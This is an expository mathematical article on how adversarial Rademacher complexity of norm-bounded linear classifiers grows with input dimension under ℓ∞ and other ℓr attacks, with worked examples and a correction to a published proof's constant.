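# Dimension dependence of adversarial Rademacher complexity for linear classifiers

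## Linear classifiers, ℓ∞ attacks and Rademacher complexity

Adversarial Rademacher complexity limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data when an attacker may alter every input slightly. Linear classifiers label an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. Without an attacker, the usual bound for them depends on the size of the weights, the size of the data and the number n of training examples, but not explicitly on the number d of input coordinates. When the attacker may shift each coordinate by up to ε, the bound gains a term that grows as d^(1−1/p), where p is the exponent in the norm that limits the weights. This term depends on d because the effect of the attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be much larger than the limited norm. How much this matters for a real classifier depends on the data, the weights that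 training selects, and how closely the worst-case bound follows actual error.

### The gap that prompted the work

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The standard defence, adversarial training, repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and fits the model to the changed version. A model's robust accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly under such an attack. In 2018, the models behind the best-known results on images fit the training set very well but had poor robust accuracy on new images. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) cite a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, that had about 96% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images. Ordinary training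 leaves a far smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

Adversarial training still produces a large gap between training and test error. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-19, an older convolutional network, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Robust error was 0.02% on the training set and 58.92% on the test set, a gap of 58.90 points. With ordinary training and unaltered images, the gap was 10.45 points.

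Newer methods have much smaller gaps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) compares eight of them on a wide residual network at the same attack radius and reports gaps of 2.86 to 10.36 points, the smallest for its own method. Most of the narrowing seems to come from lower robust training accuracy. Adding each gap to the matching test accuracy gives only 64% to 68%, against 96% in the 2018 example. Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, ranged from 50.67% to 54.56%, which is not far above 47%, though the comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ. When training stops also matters. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at epoch 108 of 200. After that, the training error kept falling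 while the test error rose, a pattern called robust overfitting. Some other models have reached higher test accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%.

All of these are deep networks, which a theorem about linear classifiers does not directly explain. Linear classifiers are attractive to study because the worst attack on them has an exact formula, so its effect on a generalisation bound can be worked out by hand. The dimension dependence found in this line of work is still a concern. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists it among the known difficulties of robust generalisation and describes it as unavoidable without extra structure.

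### Margins and norms

A linear classifier has a weight vector w with d coordinates. It labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the inner product ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. If y is the true label, also +1 or −1, the margin is y⟨w,x⟩, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. For example, if w = (2, −1, 2), x = (1, −1, 0.5) and y = +1, the inner product is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the margin is also 4. If the true label were −1, the margin would be −4 and the prediction would be wrong.

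Multiplying w by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no prediction, so a margin means little without some measure of the size of w. The ℓp norm provides one:

‖w‖_p = (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1,

with ‖w‖∞ standing for the largest |wⱼ|. The vector (2, −1, 2) has ‖w‖₁ = 5, ‖w‖₂ = 3 and ‖w‖∞ = 2. The theory concerns the class of all linear classifiers with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, for a fixed exponent p and a fixed limit W.

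Every p has a dual exponent q, the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The exponent 2 is its own dual, while 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. The ℓq norm is then the dual norm of the ℓp norm, and Hölder's inequality connects the two:

|⟨w,x⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_p · ‖x‖_q.

For x = (1, −1, 0.5) the norms are ‖x‖₂ = 1.5 and ‖x‖∞ = 1. Hölder's inequality therefore bounds ⟨w,x⟩ by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 with p = 2 and by 5 × 1 = 5 with p = 1, while the true value is 4. The inequality is sharp because for every x some w of norm W attains the bound. With p = 2, that w points in the same direction as x. With p = 1, it can have a single nonzero coordinate, placed where x has its largest absolute value, so in the example (W, 0, 0) gives ⟨w,x⟩ = W. Hence the largest value of ⟨w,x⟩ over the class is exactly W‖x‖_q, and most of the later argument relies on this result.

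### The worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier

In an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the attacker replaces x with some x′ that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate. The attacker knows w and y and chooses x′ to make the margin as small as possible. The margin is a sum with one term per coordinate, and changing one coordinate does not limit how much the others can change, so the attacker can minimise each term separately.

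Suppose y = +1. Where wⱼ is positive, the term wⱼx′ⱼ is smallest at x′ⱼ = xⱼ − ε. Where wⱼ is negative, it is smallest at x′ⱼ = xⱼ + ε. Either way the attacker moves the coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the term falls by ε|wⱼ|. Where wⱼ = 0 the coordinate has no influence. For y = −1 all the directions reverse and the reductions stay the same. Adding them up gives the robust margin, the margin left after the worst attack:

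min y⟨w,x′⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, the attacker turns (1, −1, 0.5) into (0.9, −0.9, 0.4). The new inner product is 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.5, which agrees with 4 − 0.1 × 5. The attacker cannot change the prediction until ε reaches 4/5 = 0.8, when the altered input (0.2, −0.2, −0.3) has inner product zero.

The deduction ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example. It depends on the ℓ1 norm of w no matter which norm the learner constrains, and the two norms can differ greatly. For 28 × 28 images, a weight vector with all 784 entries equal to 1/28 has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 28, whereas a vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 has both norms equal to 1. An attacker with ε = 0.1 reduces the margin by 2.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

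### Rademacher complexity and the generalisation bound

A learner has n labelled examples (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ), drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The training risk of a classifier is its average loss on these examples, its population risk is its expected loss on a fresh draw, and the generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training risk. Because a learning algorithm chooses the classifier after looking at the sample, a bound on the gap has to hold for the whole class at once.

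An older way to get such a guarantee is to use the VC-dimension, a complexity measure that usually depends on the number of parameters. Daniel Cullina and colleagues showed in 2018 that the VC-dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack, so it could not explain the larger robust gap. Rademacher complexity depends instead on the norms of the weights and the data, and it can increase under attack.

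Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, introduce Rademacher complexity by imagining that the sample is split at random into two equal halves and one classifier's error rates on them are compared. If σᵢ is +1 for an example in one half and −1 for an example in the other, the difference between the error rates is (2/n) Σσᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise. If, for a typical random split, some classifier in the class makes this difference large, its low error on one half is poor evidence about its error on the other.

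The formal definition keeps the sample fixed and averages over the signs. For a class H of real-valued functions of an example z, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

Rad(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with probability one half. A class with only one function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class whose functions take the values ±1 and can match every sign pattern on the sample has complexity 1.

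If the loss takes values between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every classifier in the class satisfies

population risk ≤ training risk + 2B · Rad(loss class) + 3B √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The loss class is the set of functions obtained by applying the loss to each classifier. Yin and colleagues give the bound in this form. Xiao and colleagues have 2 in the middle term, without a factor of B. This is enough because one can divide the loss by B, apply the bound for losses in [0,1], and multiply the result by B. The two bounds agree when B = 1.

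Bandeira and colleagues' proof, for losses in [0,1], has three steps. First, replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, so the largest gap stays close to its mean by McDiarmid's inequality, which controls functions that no single input can change very much. Second, the proof uses another, imaginary sample from the same distribution to represent the population risk. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the imaginary sample does not alter the joint distribution, so the differences can be given random signs, and splitting the result into two equal halves gives the factor 2. The resulting bound uses the complexity averaged over samples. Third, replacing this average with the complexity of the sample actually drawn makes the constant in the last term larger.

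That last term is small for ordinary sample sizes. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.13 for n = 1,000 and 0.018 for n = 50,000. It does not depend on d or the classifier, so the attack can affect the bound only through the complexity.

### From the loss to the margin

The losses have the form φ(y⟨w,x⟩), where φ never increases as the margin y⟨w,x⟩ grows and has Lipschitz constant L, so its value changes by at most L times the change in the margin. The usual example is the ramp loss of width γ, which equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Because it equals 1 on every misclassified example, an upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

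Computing the complexity of the loss class directly would be awkward. The contraction inequality, which goes back to Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, makes it unnecessary:

Rad(loss class) ≤ L · Rad(margin class).

With one training example, averaging over the two signs gives half the largest difference φ(a) − φ(b), where a and b are the margins of two classifiers in the class. The Lipschitz condition makes this at most L/2 times the largest |a − b|, which equals L times the Rademacher complexity of the margins. With more examples, the same step applies to each σᵢ in turn while the rest of the sum is held fixed.

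The same argument applies under attack. Because φ is nonincreasing, the attacker maximises the loss by minimising the margin, so the worst-case loss is φ(y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁). The complexity of the set of robust-margin functions is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, and by the contraction inequality, the complexity of the adversarial loss class is at most L times this quantity. Because this is only an upper bound, a lower bound for the margins does not automatically carry over to the losses.

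### The complexity of linear classifiers without an attack

The standard Rademacher complexity, with no attacker, has a closed form. The label drops out at once, since σᵢyᵢ is again a fair random sign, and linearity lets the sum move inside the inner product:

Rad = (1/n) E_σ [ sup over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of ⟨w, Σσᵢxᵢ⟩ ] = (W/n) E_σ ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖_q.

The second equality follows from the sharp form of Hölder's inequality above. The class fits random signs better when the signed sum of the data vectors is longer in the dual norm. Suppose there are two data points, with p = 2 and W = 1. If x₁ = (1,0,0) and x₂ = (0,1,0), the signed sum always has length √2 and the complexity is √2/2 ≈ 0.71. If both points are (1,0,0), the sum has length 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the complexity falls to 0.5, because a classifier cannot give two identical inputs different outputs.

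For p = 2 the closed form leads to a short bound. The mean length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. In the mean square, E[σᵢσₖ] = 0 removes the cross terms for i ≠ k, and only Σ‖xᵢ‖₂² remains. If every example has ‖xᵢ‖₂ ≤ r, then

Rad ≤ Wr/√n.

Combining this with the contraction inequality for the ramp loss gives the margin bound that Bandeira and colleagues derive for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that maximise the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most the average ramp loss on the training set plus 2Wr/(γ√n) plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For W = r = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.20 and 0.04. For fixed W and r, neither term depends on the input dimension.

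For p = 1 the dual norm is the maximum, and the complexity is W/n times the expected largest of the d numbers |Σᵢσᵢxᵢⱼ|, one for each coordinate j. Suppose that no entry of the data exceeds r∞ in absolute value. Dropping the absolute values leaves 2d signed sums Z, and each satisfies E[e^(λZ)] ≤ e^(λ²nr∞²/2) for every λ > 0, because the average of e^a and e^(−a) is at most e^(a²/2). The exponential of the largest sum is no more than the total of all 2d exponentials. Taking logarithms gives

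E[max Z] ≤ ln(2d)/λ + λnr∞²/2,

and the best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into r∞√(2n ln(2d)). Therefore

Rad ≤ W r∞ √(2 ln(2d)/n).

Here d does appear, but in the factor √(2 ln(2d)), which grows only from about 3.8 to 5.4 as d increases from 784 to a million.

In the standard setting, the p = 2 bound depends on the dimension d only through r, which can grow with d. For example, an image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 28, and a finer version of the same image can have a larger one. Replacing the margins with robust margins adds at most εWd^(1−1/p)/√n to the complexity, a term that does not depend on the size of the data. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same growth in d.

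## The upper and lower bounds for ℓ∞ attacks

For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, Yin and colleagues bounded the adversarial Rademacher complexity from above and below, and the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. Write Rad_std for the standard complexity of the class ‖w‖_p ≤ W on a given sample, and Rad_adv for the adversarial complexity of the same class on the same sample. Their Theorem 2 concerns a constant c between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the sample, d, n or p:

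max{Rad_std, cεW d^(1/q)/√n} ≤ Rad_adv ≤ Rad_std + εW d^(1/q)/√n.

The theorem holds for every set of n labelled examples, wherever the data come from. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the left-hand side is at least c/2 times the right-hand side.

An attack therefore never lowers the complexity. When p > 1, the complexity grows at least as fast as d^(1/q) for fixed ε, W and n, even if every input in the sample is zero. When p = 1, 1/q is 0, so d^(1/q) equals 1. In their slides for the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the paper appeared, Yin and colleagues call this growth an "unavoidable dimension dependence" unless p = 1. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh independently proved a similar upper bound in 2018, but no lower bound.

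The proof below starts from an exact formula for Rad_adv. It differs from the preprint's proof at one step, where the preprint uses a substitution that overestimates the complexity. The theorem still holds, but with a smaller c than the preprint's proof would allow.

### An exact formula

The robust margin of example i is yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁. Putting this into the definition of Rademacher complexity and collecting terms gives

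Rad_adv = (1/n) E_σ [ sup over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ ],

where u = Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ is a vector with d entries and v = εΣσᵢ is a single number. The labels do not drop out as they do without an attack, since σᵢ also multiplies the deduction ε‖w‖₁, which contains no label.

Now fix the signs, so that u and v are constants, and look at one coordinate. Its contribution is wⱼuⱼ − v|wⱼ|. For a given size |wⱼ|, the best sign for wⱼ is the sign of uⱼ, and the contribution becomes |wⱼ|(|uⱼ| − v). If |uⱼ| is larger than v, putting weight on the coordinate increases the total. If |uⱼ| is smaller than v, any weight there reduces it, and the best choice is wⱼ = 0. Dropping those coordinates and applying the sharp form of Hölder's inequality to the others gives

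Rad_adv = (W/n) E‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q,

where (|u| − v)₊ is the vector whose j-th entry is |uⱼ| − v if this is positive and 0 otherwise.

For positive v, this operation is soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by v, stopping if it reaches zero. For negative v, every entry moves away from zero by |v|. The sign of v depends on whether the random signs contain more +1s or more −1s. A sign of +1 on an example favours classifiers with a large robust margin there, and a sign of −1 favours those with a small one. The attack lowers a classifier's margin on every example by the same amount, so it makes patterns with mostly +1s harder to fit and patterns with mostly −1s easier.

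For an example that can be worked by hand, let the sample be x₁ = (1, 0.3) and x₂ = (1, −0.1), both with label +1, and let p = 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.3.

| Signs σ₁, σ₂ | u | v | Entries after thresholding | Their ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 norm of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (2, 0.2) | 0.6 | (1.4, 0) | 1.40 | 2.01 |
| −1, −1 | (−2, −0.2) | −0.6 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.72 | 2.01 |
| +1, −1 | (0, 0.4) | 0 | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
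| −1, +1 | (0, −0.4) | 0 | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaging the norms over the four rows and dividing by n = 2 gives Rad_adv ≈ 0.615 and Rad_std ≈ 0.602. The attack greatly reduces the norm in the first row and increases the norm in the second row by slightly more than that reduction, so the two changes almost cancel.

### From the formula to the bounds

This cancellation also leads to the general proof. A sign pattern σ and its negative −σ are equally likely. Going from one to the other reverses the signs of u and v but leaves |u| unchanged. With t = |v|, averaging over each such pair gives

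Rad_adv = (W/2n) E[ ‖(|u| − t)₊‖_q + ‖|u| + t‖_q ],

where |u| + t means that t is added to every entry.

For the upper bound, no entry of (|u| − t)₊ exceeds the matching entry of |u|, so the left-hand norm in the brackets is at most ‖u‖_q. By the triangle inequality, the other norm is at most ‖u‖_q plus the norm of a vector with all d entries equal to t, which is t·d^(1/q). Half the total is therefore at most ‖u‖_q + t·d^(1/q)/2. The mean of (W/n)‖u‖_q is Rad_std, which leaves

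Rad_adv ≤ Rad_std + T, with T = εW d^(1/q) · E|Σσᵢ| / (2n).

For the lower bound, the triangle inequality works in the other direction: the sum of the two norms is at least the norm of the sum of the two vectors. Where |uⱼ| ≥ t, the entries add up to 2|uⱼ|. Where |uⱼ| < t, they add up to |uⱼ| + t, which is more than 2|uⱼ|. Every entry of the sum is thus at least 2|uⱼ|, and half its norm is at least ‖u‖_q. This proves Rad_adv ≥ Rad_std. Every entry is also at least t, so half the norm is at least t·d^(1/q)/2, and Rad_adv ≥ T. Together,

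max{Rad_std, T} ≤ Rad_adv ≤ Rad_std + T.

The right-hand side is at most twice the left-hand side, so these bounds determine Rad_adv to within a factor of two.

What remains is the size of E|Σσᵢ|, the average distance from zero of a sum of n random signs. The mean square of the sum is exactly n, so the mean absolute value is at most √n. Khintchine's inequality, which compares the mean absolute value of a sum of randomly signed numbers with its root mean square, gives at least √(n/2). For a plain sum of signs, one can check both limits directly. When n is even, E|Σσᵢ| equals n times the probability that the signs balance exactly. Its ratio to √n rises from 0.707 at n = 2 towards √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. For odd n the ratio falls from 1 at n = 1 towards the same limit. Hence

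εW d^(1/q)/(2√(2n)) ≤ T ≤ εW d^(1/q)/(2√n),

which proves the theorem with c = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354 and an upper bound half as large as the published one. For large n, T is close to 0.4 εW d^(1/q)/√n.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove the same two bounds, with the same constants, as a special case of a theorem that also covers other attack norms. For the upper bound, they split the supremum of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ into a supremum for each term. The u term gives Rad_std. The v term is zero when v is positive and |v| times the largest possible ‖w‖₁ when v is negative. These two cases are equally likely, which gives the factor 1/2. For the lower bound, they use the symmetry of the random signs to write Rad_adv in three equivalent ways and average two of them at a time, so that either the u term or the v term cancels. This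 proof is shorter than the one through the exact formula because it never solves the maximisation over w, but it does not give the value of Rad_adv.

Neither constant can be improved. If every input in the sample is zero, then Rad_std = 0 and both bounds reduce to Rad_adv = T. With one such input, T = εW d^(1/q)/2, which is the upper limit. With two, T = εW d^(1/q)/4, which is the lower limit.

Nonzero inputs can also reach the upper bound. Take d = 1, W = 1, ε = 0.5 and two training examples with x = 1. If their labels agree, Rad_adv = 0.5, the same as Rad_std. If the labels differ, Rad_adv = 0.625, which equals Rad_std + T. The labels therefore affect Rad_adv, although they appear in neither bound.

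### The substitution in the published proof

In Appendix A of the preprint, Yin and colleagues also start from the supremum of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖₁. They write ‖w‖₁ as ⟨w, sgn(w)⟩, where sgn(w) is the vector of the signs of w. They then argue that the best w has the same signs as u, and in equation (10) they replace sgn(w) by sgn(u). The expression becomes linear in w, and Hölder's inequality turns it into

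(W/n) E‖u − v·sgn(u)‖_q.

Every nonzero entry of the best w in the original supremum has the sign of the matching entry of u, but after the replacement the supremum again ranges over all w in the class, including vectors whose signs disagree with u. Where the signs disagree, the term −v·wⱼ·sgn(uⱼ) equals +v|wⱼ|, so it adds to the objective instead of subtracting from it. When v is larger than |uⱼ|, this gain outweighs the loss from the wrong sign, and the coordinate adds v − |uⱼ| per unit of weight when it should add nothing. The published formula therefore uses the absolute value of |uⱼ| − v where the exact formula uses its positive part.

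The difference already appears when d = n = W = 1 and |x| < ε. If σ = +1, the quantity to maximise is ywx − ε|w|, which is never positive, so the supremum is 0, attained at w = 0. If σ = −1, the quantity is ε|w| − ywx, and its maximum over |w| ≤ 1 is ε + |x|. The complexity is the average of the two, (|x| + ε)/2. The published formula gives the same value for σ = −1 but ε − |x| for σ = +1, so its average is ε. With x = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the true complexity is 0.07 and the formula gives 0.1. In the two-example sample tabulated above, the formula gives 0.622 instead of 0.615, because of the single entry where v = 0.6 exceeds |uⱼ| = 0.2.

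The upper bound in the paper still follows, since the formula is never smaller than the true value as long as each entry of sgn(u) is +1 or −1. The proof of the lower bound needs repair, because a lower bound on the formula need not hold for a smaller true value. With the sharp constant in Khintchine's inequality, the published argument would give c = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. This is too large, because with two training inputs, both at zero, Rad_adv is εW d^(1/q)/4, and c = 1/√2 would require at least twice as much. The theorem only asserts that some constant c exists, so it still holds, with c = 1/(2√2).

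The published lower bound also needs care when uⱼ = 0, because it takes the ℓq norm of sgn(u) to be d^(1/q), which requires all d entries to be +1 or −1. A pixel that is blank in every training image has uⱼ = 0 for every sign pattern, so with the usual convention sgn(0) = 0 it would drop out of the formula. The exact formula doesn't depend on how sgn(0) is defined. In that formula, a blank pixel contributes |v| when v is negative and 0 otherwise, so it adds to the complexity.

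The ICML version of the paper has the same theorem with the same unspecified constant, and Yin and colleagues put the proof in a supplement. The proceedings entry lists no erratum. The paper's other results don't depend on the constant's exact value. Its multiclass bound uses the substitution only to bound a complexity from above, and its lower bound for neural networks relies on Theorem 2 only up to a constant.

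### The size of the attack term

Suppose a linear classifier for 28 × 28 images has weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the training set has 1,000 examples, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. Then d = 784 and d^(1/2) = 28, so T lies between 2.8/(2√2000) ≈ 0.031 and 2.8/(2√1000) ≈ 0.044. If Rad_std is negligible, Rad_adv lies in the same range. The mean of |Σσᵢ| for 1,000 signs is about 25.2, which gives T ≈ 0.035. The corresponding term in the published bound is 0.089. Under the constraint ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the upper limit on T is only 0.1/(2√1000) ≈ 0.0016.

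The next table gives T for three image sizes and four exponents, with the same n, ε and W = 1, computed using the exact mean of |Σσᵢ|.

| Image size | d | p = 1 | p = 4/3 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 0.035 | 0.99 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 0.0013 | 0.0094 | 0.071 | 3.96 |

Each step down the table quadruples the number of pixels, which doubles T for p = 2 and quadruples it for p = ∞. Since T falls as 1/√n, keeping it constant for p = 2 requires n to grow in proportion to d. Reducing T to 0.01 for p = 2 takes about 12,500 examples for 28 × 28 images and about 50,000 for 56 × 56 images.

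The columns compare classes of different sizes, since the constraint ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 allows far fewer classifiers than ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. By Hölder's inequality applied to |w| and a vector of ones, the largest ℓ1 norm in the class ‖w‖_p ≤ W is W d^(1/q), which a vector with d equal entries attains. So T is ε times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class, multiplied by E|Σσᵢ|/(2n). To admit every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 in 784 dimensions, an ℓ1 constraint would need W = 28, and T would again be 0.035. An ℓ1 constraint therefore helps only if classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm fit the data well.

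With a ramp loss of width γ, the attack term adds at most 2T/γ to the bound on the robust error rate. For the 28 × 28 classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, this is about 0.07 when γ = 1 and about 0.7 when γ = 0.1, which makes the guarantee almost useless in the second case.

### Comparison with the standard complexity

Yin and colleagues contrast T with the standard complexity, which "does not have an explicit dimension dependence". The standard complexity can still depend on dimension implicitly. Rad_std equals (W/n)E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖_q, and the ℓq norm of a vector whose d entries have a fixed typical size b is about b·d^(1/q), which has the same dimension factor as T.

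One can make this precise for any sample. Let bⱼ be the root mean square of coordinate j over the n training inputs. Khintchine's inequality also holds for signed sums of unequal numbers, and it gives E|Σσᵢxᵢⱼ| ≥ bⱼ√(n/2) for each coordinate. The mean of a norm is at least the norm of the means, so

Rad_std ≥ (W/√(2n)) · (b₁^q + … + b_d^q)^(1/q).

If all the bⱼ equal b, the right-hand side is W b d^(1/q)/√(2n). Dividing the upper limit on T by this, W, n and d^(1/q) all cancel:

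T / Rad_std ≤ ε/(√2·b), and therefore Rad_adv ≤ (1 + 0.71 ε/b) · Rad_std.

So for data of this kind, the attack increases the complexity by at most a factor that depends on ε/b, in any dimension and for any p. When the bⱼ differ, the same bound holds with b replaced by their q-th power mean, ((b₁^q + … + b_d^q)/d)^(1/q). For an attack of size 8/255 on pixels with root mean square 0.5, the complexity increases by at most 4.4% at any image resolution.

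Awasthi and colleagues prove an upper bound on Rad_std with the same growth. For 1 < p ≤ 2, Rad_std is at most a constant times (W/n) times a norm of the data matrix. This norm is the ℓq norm of the d coordinates' ℓ2 norms, each taken over all examples. Each ℓ2 norm here is b√n, so the matrix norm is b√n·d^(1/q). The constant depends only on p. It is 1 for p = 2, about 1.32 for p = 4/3, and grows roughly as 0.6√q as p approaches 1. The bound is never larger than earlier ones, which took the norm of each example before combining the examples. For these p, the standard complexity therefore grows as d^(1/q) when the typical coordinate size is fixed. At p = 1, T has no dimension factor, and the standard bound depends on d only through its factor √(2 ln(2d)).

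For p = 2, the exact formula gives a sharper comparison than adding T. For each coordinate, the squares of the two entries in the paired formula add up to at most 2uⱼ² + 2t². The average of two numbers is at most their root mean square, so half the sum of the two norms is at most √(‖u‖₂² + d·t²). The mean of ‖u‖₂² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, and the mean of t² is ε²n. If r² is the average squared length of the inputs, the result is

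Rad_adv ≤ W √(r² + ε²d) / √n.

Without the attack, the standard bound is Wr/√n. The attack changes the bound as if every input had an extra perpendicular component of length ε√d, which adds little to the input's length when it is relatively short. For example, 784 pixels with root mean square 0.3 give r = 8.4. With n = 1,000, W = 1 and ε = 0.1, the standard bound is 0.266 and the adversarial bound is 0.280, whereas adding T to the standard bound would give 0.301. For coordinates of typical size b, the adversarial bound is √(1 + (ε/b)²) times the standard one, so the relative increase is roughly proportional to (ε/b)² when ε/b is small.

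With a single training example, the cancellation can be complete. If n = 1 and every coordinate of x has absolute value b ≥ ε, the paired formula is W times the average of (b − ε)d^(1/q) and (b + ε)d^(1/q), so Rad_adv equals Rad_std for every p and d. Rad_adv exceeds Rad_std only when ε > b, where it is W(b + ε)d^(1/q)/2.

### When the dimension factor is a real addition

If ‖x‖_q instead stays fixed as d grows, the typical coordinate shrinks as 1/d^(1/q), while the attacker may still move each coordinate by ε. The ratio ε/b therefore grows as d^(1/q), and so does the limit on how much T can add relative to Rad_std. When Yin and colleagues enlarged images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 patch, they halved the pixel values to preserve the ℓ2 norm.

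Whether a larger d matters therefore depends on where the additional coordinates come from. Start again from the 28 × 28 image with r = 8.4 and T ≈ 0.035, and make it 56 × 56 in three ways:

- Copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 patch without changing its value doubles both r and ε√d. The standard complexity and T both double, and their ratio stays the same.
- Copying each pixel and halving its value leaves r at 8.4. The standard complexity is unchanged for p = 2, and T doubles to 0.071.
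- Surrounding the image with a blank border also leaves the standard complexity unchanged and doubles T.

In the last two cases, the bound from the p = 2 formula rises from 0.280 to 0.319. The blank border raises the bound even though it carries no information about the label. The class ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 includes classifiers with large weights on the border, and the attacker can change those pixels as much as any others. The complexity covers the whole class, even though a classifier with zero weight on the border loses nothing on clean images and is harder to attack.

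T can exceed Rad_std only if ε is larger than √2 times the q-th power mean of the bⱼ. In dense data, where all coordinates have about the same size, an attack this strong can erase most of the input. When no coordinate of x exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can replace x with the zero vector. Then ⟨w,x′⟩ is zero for every w, so no linear classifier has a positive robust margin at x. In sparse data, a much weaker attack can meet the condition on ε. If each input has a few coordinates of size 1 and zeros elsewhere, a power mean over thousands of coordinates can be far below 0.1 when q is small, and a classifier that uses only the large coordinates can still withstand an attack with ε = 0.1.

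## Other attack norms and more than two classes

An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can change each coordinate of the input by up to ε, while other attacks limit the change to the input as a whole. An ℓ2 attack can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, and an ℓ1 attack can make changes whose absolute values add up to at most ε. In general, an ℓr attack replaces x with some x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε. From here on, r is the exponent of the attack and R is the length of the inputs.

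Let r′ be the dual exponent of r, meaning 1/r + 1/r′ = 1. By the sharp form of Hölder's inequality, the worst ℓr attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_r′, so the robust margin is y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖_r′. In the earlier example with w = (2, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 0.5, the worst ℓ2 attack by 0.3 and the worst ℓ1 attack by 0.2. The ℓ2 attack moves x in the direction −yw, and the ℓ1 attack changes only one coordinate, chosen so that |w_i| is largest.

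### The bounds for any ℓr attack

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for every sample and all exponents p and r of at least 1,

max{Rad_std, εWD/(2√(2n))} ≤ Rad_adv ≤ Rad_std + εWD/(2√n), with D = max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1).

For r = ∞, D is d^(1/q) and the bounds are those of the previous section. The same proof works for other r, because the symmetry argument applies to any norm of w. The attack norm matters only through the largest value of ‖w‖_r′ in the class ‖w‖_p ≤ W, so the only new step is a lemma showing that this value is WD.

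To prove it, take W = 1 and suppose first that p ≤ r′. If ‖w‖_p = 1, no entry of w exceeds 1 in absolute value, so |wⱼ|^r′ ≤ |wⱼ|^p for every j. Summing over j gives ‖w‖_r′ ≤ 1. A vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere attains this bound.

Now suppose that p > r′. Hölder's inequality, applied to the numbers |wⱼ|^r′ and a vector of ones, gives

Σ|wⱼ|^r′ ≤ (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(r′/p) · d^(1−r′/p).

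Taking the r′-th root gives ‖w‖_r′ ≤ d^(1/r′−1/p)‖w‖_p, where 1/r′ = 1 − 1/r. The vector whose d entries all equal d^(−1/p) attains the bound. The two extremes are thus a vector with all its weight on one coordinate and a vector with its weight spread evenly.

The table gives the exponent of d in the added term.

| Attack | Norm of w that sets the lost margin | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
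| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

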